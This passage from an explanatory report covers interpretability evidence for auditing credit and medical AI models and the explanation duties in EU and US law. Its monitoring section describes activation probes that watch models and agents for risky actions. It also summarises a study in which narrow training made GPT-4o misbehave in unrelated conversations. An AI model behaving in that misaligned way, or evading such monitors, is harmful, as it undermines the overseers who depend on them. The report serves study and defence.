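The calculation needs one backward pass per prompt, which takes far less computing than intervening on every feature in turn.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a feature-importance measure that allows for correlations between features, selected 39 features. Ablating the one it ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the second ablation changed the activations much less. The team picked this example afterwards as an illustration, so the overall results are better evidence.

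For small steering steps, the gradient prediction was almost exactly right. The coefficient of a linear probe, used as a prediction of the same effect, was typically 130 to 400 times too large. For ablations of single features, the gradient prediction got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below chance partly because it used only the last token. If a feature was active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong.

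They also checked how often each score ranked the feature with the largest steering response first. Random choice would have picked that feature in about 3 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

| Features ranked by | Steering by one standard deviation | By the feature's maximum activation | By five times the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient prediction | 28 | 16 | 5 |
| FDFI | 4 | 3 | 2 |
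| Size of the probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The gradient describes only what happens close to the current activations, so its advantage nearly disappears under strong steering. Gradient predictions can also fail when many features change at once. On a prompt about Italy, ablating either of two sets of ten features lowered the probability of the right answer, even though the gradient predictions for each set summed to an increase. Gradients are therefore a good way to shortlist features, but the auditor still has to carry out the interventions.

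On held-out prompts, ablating sets chosen by gradient had larger effects in all 28 combinations than ablating sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients. It had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average difference could have been due to the choice of tasks. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores isn't the best way to steer a model.

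Guo and colleagues also prove that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the recorded inputs never differ, no score computed from those recordings can determine its effect. Many models would fit the same data but respond differently to the intervention. This applies to A and B, because no recorded applicant has one without the other. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts of a group differed. Larger groups would cover more directions but might still miss the one that matters.

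### One name for the trigger, another for the effect

A name that describes when a feature is active may not describe its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares two features of Gemma 2. The first is active on the word "primary", but steering with it doesn't make the model write about primary things. At high strength, the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The second isn't active on words about hair, but moderate steering makes the model write "her hair a mess". The paper scores features on how well they match the words that activate them and how well they promote the words associated with their direction. Few features scored highly on both. High scores for matching were common in early layers and high scores for promoting in late ones, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

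Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as successful on a standard benchmark. But a feature with a low output score may still affect the model's decisions. The score measures only whether the feature directly promotes certain words, and a feature in a middle layer could affect decisions through later layers.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, named features by their effects on the model's output. One of their methods converts the feature's direction into a list of words it promotes or suppresses. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which words become more or less likely. In both, a language model turns the list into a description. To test a description, they gave a judge model three sets of text, one generated while the feature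 was amplified and two generated while other features were amplified, and asked it to pick the set that matched the description.

Names based on activating inputs were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, and names based on effects were better at predicting how the feature changes the model's output. Combining the two usually worked best. For example, one feature was active on text about business competition but made the model more likely to produce words about war. Either name alone would be misleading, but together they suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

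The team compared the two names by hand for 100 features, using descriptions that had passed both tests:

- For 41, the names were similar.
- For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, as with business and war.
- For another 23, the name based on the effect was a broader version of the other.
- For 13, the names had no clear connection.

A unit's effects on the output can also help find inputs that activate it. Some features had not been active on any recorded text, so the team wrote prompts based on the words these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of such features from the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those from MLP blocks. An auditor could use this method to investigate a unit that appears inactive but might respond to unusual inputs. The method is limited to effects that single words can express, and the tests of effects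 were noisy.

An auditor of a model's decisions needs to establish a unit's effect on the output first, because a unit that changes nothing can't explain a refusal. In a scoring model the effect is easy to state, such as "lowers the credit score by 30 points". To find out who loses those points, the auditor also needs to know what activates the unit, either as a named concept or as a list of the applicants who activate it. For a chatbot that advises borrowers, the auditor has to name the effect too, because an effect like "makes the model more likely to discourage an application" can't be read off a single score.

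## What the rules require an auditor or provider to show

Suppose the auditor has established that a unit in the lending model lowers credit scores by 30 points, and that it activates for most people on parental leave. The law determines who is entitled to this information and what form it must take.

A lender can produce three kinds of evidence about a model. Outcome tests compare the model's decisions with what happened later, or across different groups, without looking inside the model. Detection evidence shows that a unit responds to a property, and interventions can show that the model uses the unit. Stated reasons explain a decision in words. None of the rules below requires interpreting individual units, although some are hard to follow without knowing a lot about how the model works.

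### Explaining an automated decision under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 15(1)(h) covers decisions that a computer makes about people without real human involvement, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The person affected can require the controller, the organisation responsible for using their data, to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

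In the leading case on what this means, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her credit standing too low (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The customer, known in the court papers as CK, wanted to know how the agency had reached this result. An Austrian court found that the agency had not told her enough.

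On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the agency must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm or a description of every step in the computation would not be enough, since few people could follow either. The Court added that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could write, "You would have qualified with an income of €34,000."

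Outcome tests can't meet this duty because they measure how the model treats groups, and CK asked about her own case. Detection alone can't meet it either, because she has to receive an explanation she can understand. That explanation can be given in terms of the data she supplied, so a lender doesn't have to tell an applicant that a particular unit was active.

The auditor's work on units is still useful because of the word "actually". Suppose a unit fires when an applicant's income has fallen but their employer has not changed, and the model then deducts 30 points. A letter that mentioned only the fall in income would be incomplete, because the model also used the answer about the employer. An auditor who had named the unit and tested the name could correct the letter, even though the applicant would never hear about the unit.

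Credit agencies have often refused to explain their scores by claiming that the formula is a trade secret. In C-203/22, the Court ruled that an agency making this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Germany's top civil court went further in October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. Janal (2026) sets out the background in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the judges rejected a blanket claim of secrecy and held that SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. They also found that six appeal courts had demanded too much proof from consumers. A lower court in Dresden must now rehear the four cases.

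Explaining the weights is easy for a traditional scorecard, which adds up a fixed number of points for each answer. It is harder for a neural network, where the weight of one answer can depend on the others. In the example, a fall in income lowers the score by 30 points for someone who still has the same employer, but might not lower it at all for someone who has changed jobs. If a quarter of applicants with a fall in income still have the same employer and the rest lose no points, the average reduction is 7.5 points, which does not match the reduction for any applicant.

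The right can apply even if the company that produced the score did not make the final decision. In an earlier SCHUFA case, in 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the credit agency could have said it made no decision, and the lender could have said it didn't know how the score worked.

### What providers owe under the AI Act

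The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, while Annex I covers regulated products, including medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

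Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. So a bank's existing credit model could stay outside the high-risk rules for years if the bank doesn't significantly change its design.

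The amendments left the wording of Articles 13 and 14 unchanged. Under the European Commission's text of Article 13, the provider must give the deployer written instructions and a system transparent enough "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. Outcome tests supply all these figures. The provider must also explain what the output means, for example that about 8% of applicants with a score of 620 later default, which it can establish without looking inside the model.

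One item on the list, closer to interpretability, requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If a credit model comes with a tool that lists the reasons for each score, the provider has to describe the tool. This item doesn't in itself require the provider to build one.

Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, on human oversight, the provider must enable the people who supervise the system for the deployer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. These tools are only an example, so a provider could also rely on training and clear documentation. But if it supplies a tool that names units, wrong names would make supervisors less able to interpret the output.

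The same article requires that supervisors be able to monitor the system for anomalies and unexpected performance. Detection may be enough to meet this requirement. If a unit reliably fires on applications that the model handles badly, a loan officer can send those applications for manual review without knowing what they have in common.

The provider also has to keep technical documentation for the authorities and, where the Act requires an outside assessment, for the assessor. For credit models, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation must contain. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

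Point 2(b) of the annex covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", what the system is designed to optimise, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The point is about "design specifications", which suggests that the provider has to explain what its engineers chose, not what training produced. It could do so by describing the type of model, the data fields and the target, such as default within two years. On this reading, "parameters" does not have its engineering meaning of the model's weights, and nobody could explain the relevance of each of billions of weights.

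Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures that deployers need to interpret outputs. Again, the provider writes a document, and the annex doesn't prescribe a particular measure. Point 2(g) requires dated and signed test reports, with measures of accuracy and of "potentially discriminatory impacts". Outcome tests can supply these measures.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) takes a more demanding view. It describes the documentation as an account of how the system reaches its decisions, and interpretability research as the obvious source for that account. Even if that view is right, the evidence may not be stable enough. In 73% of pairs of equally defensible analyses of one small model, Mahale's method would have put two different statements on file.

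The 2026 amendments also affect how an auditor can test for detection. To find out whether a unit detects applicants' ethnicity, someone must know the ethnicity of the applicants in the probe set, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The Act's new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use this data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. Providers must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and they may not let other parties access it, which seems to rule out sending the annotated applications to an outside auditor. The auditor may have to write the tests and have the provider run them.

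### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Articles 13 and 14 cover the provider's duties to the deployer. Under the European Commission's text of Article 86, a person affected by a decision can require the deployer to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and has, in the person's view, harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

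An explanation under this duty must be in words, but it needn't describe the model's internals. A bank might write: "Our model gave you a score of 590, and a loan officer refused your application because we require 600. The score was low mainly because your income fell last year." The first sentence explains the system's role in the decision, and the second gives the main reason for it. If the model was in fact reacting to something else, the second sentence is false, and it is hard to see how the explanation could be meaningful. The bank therefore needs some way to check the reason it gives.

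Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical impact because the GDPR provides an overlapping right. Article 86 could still matter where a person makes the final decision, as the loan officer does here, because the GDPR right covers only decisions made without real human involvement. It doesn't help most patients, since medical devices come under Annex I, which the article doesn't cover.

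It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Future of Life Institute's page on Article 86 gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the July amendments did not change that. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for existing systems also suggests that no one can use the right yet. It frees both deployers and providers from nearly the whole Act, though not from the prohibitions, unless the system changes significantly after that date. On this reading, a borrower whom a bank refuses today would have to rely on the GDPR.

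National courts have already referred questions about the article to the EU Court of Justice. In case C-806/24, a Bulgarian court asked whether a consumer is entitled to learn how a telecoms company's automated system works and which elements and parameters it uses (Official Journal of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, 2025). Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) summarises the other questions, including whether a court can make the company hand over its source code.

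Another case, C-245/25, is closer to the difference between detecting and naming. According to EU Law Radar, the referring court asked whether the right to an explanation is satisfied if an expert has checked the AI's result using professional skill and experience. If the answer is yes, an experienced loan officer could approve a refusal as correct without being able to say why, and the applicant would have no reasons to challenge. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) takes the opposite position on behalf of European consumer organisations. It argues that the article must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

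These cases may not produce an answer. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued in May that neither could yet succeed under Article 86, and that both had structural problems apart from timing.

### When an explanation rules nothing out

European law assumes that a lender can give an applicant a short, informative explanation of its model. Ulrike von Luxburg, a professor of machine learning theory at the University of Tübingen, disputes this for complex models in an invited talk scheduled for 9 December in Paris at NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference. According to the talk's title, only simple functions have informative explanations, and this has consequences for the AI Act.

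The mathematics is in a paper by von Luxburg's group. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study explanations that a separate method produces for one decision of a finished model. They consider four kinds, all for tabular data such as loan forms:

- A gradient lists how fast the score changes with each answer.
- SHAP divides the score among the answers, according to how much the average score changes when each answer is known.
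- An anchor is a rule such as "income below €32,000 and debts above €10,000", along with the share of applicants matching the rule who get the same decision.
- A counterfactual is a similar application that would have had the opposite result.

Their definition starts from what the recipient already knows. Let *F* be the set of all models the recipient considers possible. After hearing the decision on application *x*₀, the recipient can discard every model that would have decided differently. Call the remaining set *F*(predict). After hearing the explanation as well, the recipient can discard every model that doesn't fit it, which leaves the smaller set *F*(explain). Now draw a random sample *S* of other applications. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

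probability that *F*(explain) allows fewer patterns of predictions on *S* than *F*(predict) > 0

An explanation is uninformative if, whatever the sample size, it has no chance of ruling out a way of treating other people that the decision alone did not rule out.

The bank's letter about an income of €34,000 shows why this can fail. Suppose the applicant wonders how the model would treat 1,000 other applications. For any pattern of acceptances and refusals, a sufficiently deep decision tree can produce that pattern and still refuse the applicant at €30,000 and accept them at €34,000, because it can put a tiny box around each application and give each box its own decision. The letter therefore doesn't rule out any of these patterns. It doesn't even guarantee that the model would accept someone with €34,500.

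The theorems cover each method in turn. A function is Lipschitz if its output can't change faster than some fixed rate.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on how steep it is | The steepness is limited and can't change faster than a fixed rate |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
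| Anchor that holds for only some matching applicants | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor that holds for all matching applicants | (none of these cases) | The model is a decision tree, however deep |
| Counterfactual with no guarantee that it is the closest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree has a known maximum depth, or the function is Lipschitz at a known rate and the letter gives the counterfactual's score |
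| Closest possible counterfactual | (none of these cases) | The model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

The proofs for gradients use a similar method. Bending a smooth function in a tiny region around *x*₀ can give it any gradient at *x*₀ without changing its predictions on the sample. So if tiny wiggles are allowed, even a model that is almost a straight line can have an uninformative gradient.

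The negative results assume that every combination of answers is possible and that the method computes its explanation exactly. They also assume that the recipient knows only that the model belongs to *F*, and may discard a model only if the explanation definitely excludes it. Günther and colleagues show that collecting more explanations doesn't help under these assumptions. The results showing that one explanation is uninformative also hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors don't overlap.

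The talk's title overstates the theorems. Two kinds of explanation in the table are informative for arbitrarily complex models because they guarantee the result for a whole region. For example, if €34,000 is the closest change that would lead to acceptance, the applicant also learns that €32,000 would not have been enough. Günther and colleagues reply that, in practice, counterfactual methods search for a nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

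The negative results also require a set of models with no limit on their complexity. Any real lending model has a fixed size, and a recipient who knew that size would be in a better position, though possibly only slightly. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2^*K* end points. Before receiving a counterfactual, the recipient must allow for any scores on 2^*K* − 1 other applications, and afterwards on 2^*K* − 2. This is a substantial drop at depth 2, from 3 to 2, but at depth 10 it is only from 1,023 to 1,022. Both explanations count as informative, so the definition is very easy to satisfy. Günther and colleagues agree that satisfying it is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient.

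Whether an explanation needs to reveal how the model treats other people depends on what the explanation is for. If a lender writes "We refused you because of a missed payment in March", an applicant who made that payment can have the record corrected. The explanation is useful even though it reveals nothing about how the model treats anyone else, and checking one's own data is among the purposes of the GDPR right. The theorem matters more when applicants use an explanation to decide what to change, or to argue that the lender would have treated someone else differently. SmarterArticles mentions related work by three researchers in Germany, who found that the most popular methods can't show whether a decision was wrong.

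The theorem's limit applies to people who see only a decision and an explanation. It doesn't limit what an auditor with full access can discover, because such an auditor knows exactly which function the model computes and can run it on any application. The theorem also doesn't cover the names of units, or text and language models, which Günther and colleagues leave for later work.

The variation the EU Court of Justice suggested in C-203/22 is a counterfactual, which usually comes without a guarantee. Günther and colleagues recommend adding how simple or stable the model is, and the talk's abstract proposes adding "concrete, valid interpretations". A lender could do this by checking a range of values instead of a single point. The letter might then read: "The model accepts every applicant with an income above €34,000 whose other answers fall within these ranges." To write this truthfully,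 the lender has to verify it for the whole region, which is much easier for a shallow tree than for a large neural network.

### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before neural networks were common. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor to give a refused applicant a specific statement of the principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. It isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards.

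The official commentary on the regulation describes a way to find the principal reasons when a lender refuses an applicant based on a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Here is an invented example.

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
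|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Existing debts | 65 | 70 | 5 |
| Time with employer | 38 | 40 | 2 |

Under the commentary, the principal reasons a lender gives for denying credit, such as income, must be factors it actually scored, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The GDPR requires more, because the EU Court of Justice reads it to mean that people must be able to understand how the controller used their data.

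The calculation works because a scorecard gives each factor its own points. A lender that uses a neural network has no such points and needs another method, such as SHAP, to divide the score among the factors. Günther and colleagues note that different methods often give conflicting answers for the same decision. A lender that changed its software could therefore send different reasons to two applicants with identical files.

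In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the view that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in September 2023, it added that lenders can't just tick the nearest reason on the regulation's sample form if it isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew dozens of its older guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's current status before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons is in the regulation itself, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

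To comply with Regulation B, a lender must explain its decision in words that are true of the model. Telling an applicant that "Feature 4117 was active" would be accurate, but not specific in a way that helps them. The lender could instead say "Your income fell", but that might be inaccurate if the lender hadn't tested whether the model uses the fall in income.

### Bank supervisors and medical devices

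A bank also has to satisfy its supervisors that it understands the models it uses. The best-known American guidance is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It divides the validation of a model into three parts: checking whether its design is sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its predictions with outcomes. The 2011 text doesn't discuss explainability as such. Supervisors revise such guidance, so a bank needs to check which version applies to it.

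Outcome tests can satisfy the last part and much of the second, but not the first. To judge a design, people who didn't build the model have to understand its assumptions and limitations well enough to challenge them. Detection could help them do this, for example by showing that a credit model relies on a unit for a particular postcode. They would then have grounds to question the design even if the model's predictions had so far been accurate. They could also find that the model relies on the postcode by changing it on test applications. The guidance doesn't prescribe either method.

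For medical devices in the EU, the AI Act's high-risk duties are due to apply from 2 August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains that the 2026 amendments removed machinery from the high-risk regime but kept medical devices in it. The amendments also let the Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies, so the makers of an X-ray model don't yet know exactly what they will have to document.

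In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before manufacturers can sell them. Its documents on AI have mostly been recommendations. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles that encourage manufacturers to tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. The qualification allows for devices whose logic nobody can explain.

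In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software for public comment. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe the model, the data and the device's performance, including for different groups of patients. Most of this evidence comes from outcome tests. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, even in its final form.

American law gives some developers a reason to explain individual recommendations. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, certain software that advises health professionals isn't a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that recommends a drug could qualify by listing the test results and guidelines behind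 its advice, but a model that analyses X-rays couldn't, however well its output was explained.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | Key wording | Evidence that can meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), with C-203/22 | Controller to the person concerned | "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Reasons in words that are true of this decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 for credit, August 2028 for medical devices) | Provider to deployer | "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" | Outcome tests and written instructions |
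| AI Act, Article 14(4)(c) (same dates) | Provider to the deployer's supervisors | "correctly interpret" the output | Written guidance or training, with interpretation tools where useful |
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(b) (same dates) | Provider to authorities and outside assessors | "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" | A written account of the design |
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(e) (same dates) | Provider to authorities and outside assessors | "technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" | A written assessment of those measures |
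| AI Act, Article 86(1) (from August 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027) | Deployer to the affected person | "the main elements of the decision taken" | Reasons in words |
| Regulation B | Creditor to refused applicant | "specific" reasons, covering the principal ones | Reasons in words, naming factors the model actually used |
| SR 11-7 (2011 text) | Bank to its supervisor | "conceptual soundness" | Outcome tests and a documented review of the design, to which detection can contribute |
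| FDA transparency principles (2024, voluntary) | Manufacturer to users | logic "when available" | Outcome tests and plain descriptions |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software (draft of January 2025) | Manufacturer to the FDA | Recommends reporting performance, including by patient group | Outcome tests and a description of the model |
| Section 520(o)(1)(E), US software exemption | Developer to health professional | "independently review the basis" | Reasons in words for each recommendation |

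## Where an unnamed detector is enough for an audit, and where it is not

An auditor can end up with an unnamed detector in two ways. Annotations define what a probe for a known hazard should detect, but it may be that nobody knows which cue in the input the probe responds to. Or an SAE feature changes a model's decisions, but every attempt to describe the feature has failed. How useful either one is depends on what the auditor wants to do with it.

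### Monitoring for a known hazard

A monitor has to raise an alarm at the right moments. Someone has already named the hazard, so the auditor needs annotated examples, the monitor's precision and recall, and a rule for what happens after an alarm. Nobody needs to know which pattern in the activations triggers the monitor.

The large AI companies already work this way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short inputs did badly on long ones, so the team changed their design before Google put probes of this kind into its products. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system, built partly on linear probes, in which classifiers that use little compute screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use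 more. OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token the model generates, and sends worrying cases for closer investigation.

Monitors like these are becoming more useful because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, as Lindsey reports. But a bank that rents a closed model can't run its own probes, because it has no access to the activations.

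Banks are trying the method on models whose internals they can access. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) reported in October on a research setup that flags when an agent is about to do something risky. Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) then interviewed two Barclays analysts about their monitoring method in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*. That method is probably the one Tatsat and Shater (2026) had published in May in *Beyond the Black Box*.

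An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps and can call outside tools, such as one that looks up a balance sheet or sends an email. Before each step, the method averages the activations over the last 32 tokens and converts the result into SAE features. One linear probe on these features predicts whether the step needs a tool, and another predicts whether the next action's risk is low, medium or high. Tatsat and Shater also trained both probes directly on the activations.

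| Accuracy on held-out steps | Probe on SAE features | Probe on the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a tool, GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Needs a tool, Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 81.0% |
| Level of risk, GPT-OSS 20B | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Level of risk, Gemma 3 27B | 88.5% | 96.3% |

The unnamed probes were consistently more accurate on one benchmark, but results on another were mixed. Tatsat and Shater kept the SAE version anyway, because an investigator can trace an alarm to specific features with readable labels.

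The labels don't always help an investigator who reads them after an alarm. For GPT-OSS, the top features for needing a tool include "legal and formal language" and "coordinates, measurements", and one of the top features for risk is "motivation / overcoming challenges". Gemma's top five risk features make more sense because they all concern passwords and accounts. But the annotations defined high risk partly by tool names such as "modifypassword", so these labels may only reflect that definition. A language model wrote the labels from each feature's strongest examples, which is weak support for a name, and Tatsat and Shater don't treat them as definitive.

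Tatsat and Shater also set the top ten features to zero, which changed the GPT-OSS tool probe's prediction on 4 of 10 steps. They changed only the probe's input and left the agent's run as it was. The test therefore shows which features the probe relies on but, as they acknowledge, does not show whether the agent uses them.

The method has mixed results as a monitor. GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the tool probe flagged about three quarters of these failures. It also raised false alarms on 23% of held-out steps that needed no tool. The risk probe scored 90.3%, only slightly better than the 88.8% that always answering "low" would have scored. In one trading example, it rated all five steps high risk, including one that only looked up account information.

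A monitor's alarm also needs careful wording. According to Mannix's article, the Barclays setup "reads the mind" of agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) is more cautious about a similar result. It describes a separate small network trained to read the text that a trading agent sees before it acts, and to predict liquidation, the forced closing of a position after heavy losses. Liquidation followed in 3.2% of cases. The network's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.015 higher than the 0.1145 achieved with 25 hand-built measures. The paper concludes that a network can find some risk information in the text, but does not conclude that "the agent knew".

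### A detector that turned out to detect nothing

An unnamed detector can serve as a monitor only if it really detects the hazard. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, describe one that seemed to but didn't. They trained a Mamba network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a running summary forward, to predict stock returns from about 21 years of daily data. They then trained SAEs on its activations. In their first version, a classifier using the SAE features told rising, falling and sideways markets apart with an F1 of 1.00. A bank might have used this classifier to switch off a trading model whenever the market turned.

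The team then found two leaks. They had computed the market labels partly from the network's inputs, and training had rewarded the network for predicting those labels. With both leaks closed, the F1 fell to 0.398, compared with 0.435 for a simple logistic regression on the raw inputs and 0.364 for SAE features from an untrained network. Closing either leak alone lowered the score to about 0.40, so the perfect result had needed both. On labels that shared nothing with the inputs, the features scored 0.343, compared with 0.315 for random guessing.

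The first result had passed several ordinary checks, including tests on the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID crash, but these couldn't expose the leaks because the same leaks were present in every period. Ablation wasn't a reliable check either. Removing the last layer's active features increased the error in the predicted returns more than 6,000 times as much as removing random features did. But the network's predictions were slightly worse than always guessing the average return, so the test shows only that the features affect the output.

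Before anyone relies on an unnamed detector, an auditor should check where the annotations came from and compare the detector with a simple model and an untrained network. Even a good detector can fail once people have a reason to evade it.

### Testing whether a model encodes a protected attribute

A clear example of detection without a name comes from medicine. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. On chest X-rays the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including on data from other hospitals. Medical experts can't do this, and the team couldn't identify the cue the networks used. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. The networks still did well when the team filtered the images so heavily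 that people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

These results are enough to show that X-rays carry information about race, and waiting for someone to name the cue would only have delayed the warning. The question for an audit is usually narrower, namely whether a diagnostic network uses that information. A network trained to predict race shows only that the information is available. Glocker and colleagues (2023) studied chest X-ray models and concluded that retraining a diagnostic network's final layer to predict race can't establish that its diagnoses depend on race.

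Auditors still have a good reason to measure encoding. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that models that encode more demographic information tend to have larger differences in error rates between groups. Corrections that made a model fair at one hospital often failed at another, where models that encoded less did better. An auditor who finds strong encoding can therefore ask for tests at each new hospital without knowing which image features the model uses.

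A name helps in repairing the model. Lotter (2024) found that some of the signal came from technical differences in how hospitals take and process X-rays, such as the angle of view. Adjusting for these differences reduced a known bias, in which models more often missed disease in underserved groups. The finding only partly names the cue, but unlike an AUROC of 0.97, it gave engineers something to change.

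A probe needs annotations of the attribute, which an auditor may not have. Text descriptions of activations can suggest which attributes to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions from their natural language autoencoders included users' traits, such as gender or occupation, when the context revealed them. An auditor of a bank's chatbot could treat such a description as a lead, then collect a small annotated set to test it.

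### Comparing two versions of a model

Suppose a lender wants to replace its model, and the auditor has to find out what changed. The auditor runs the same applications through both versions and compares each feature's activity. If an unnamed feature is active on 4% of applications in the old version and 9% in the new one, the auditor has enough reason to delay the release and read the applications where the feature is active only in the new version.

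Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did something similar in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Training GPT-4o on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, had made it behave badly in unrelated conversations too. The team applied the same SAE to the model before and after this training, ranked the features by how much more active they had become, and steered with the top ones to see which affected the bad behaviour. They then read the text that activated these features and called one a "toxic persona" feature. They didn't need the name to find the feature, but it made the result much easier to understand.

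The comparison assumes that a feature is the same thing in both versions. If the lender trains a new SAE for the new model, feature 4117 in one SAE is unrelated to feature 4117 in the other. Even two large SAEs trained on the same model and data, but from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their features in a separate 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose. Using one SAE for both versions keeps the numbering consistent, but that SAE may have no feature for something that only the new model represents. The auditor should therefore report how well the SAE reconstructs each version's activations. Researchers have little experience with such comparisons because, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out, they have seldom used SAEs to follow changes during training.

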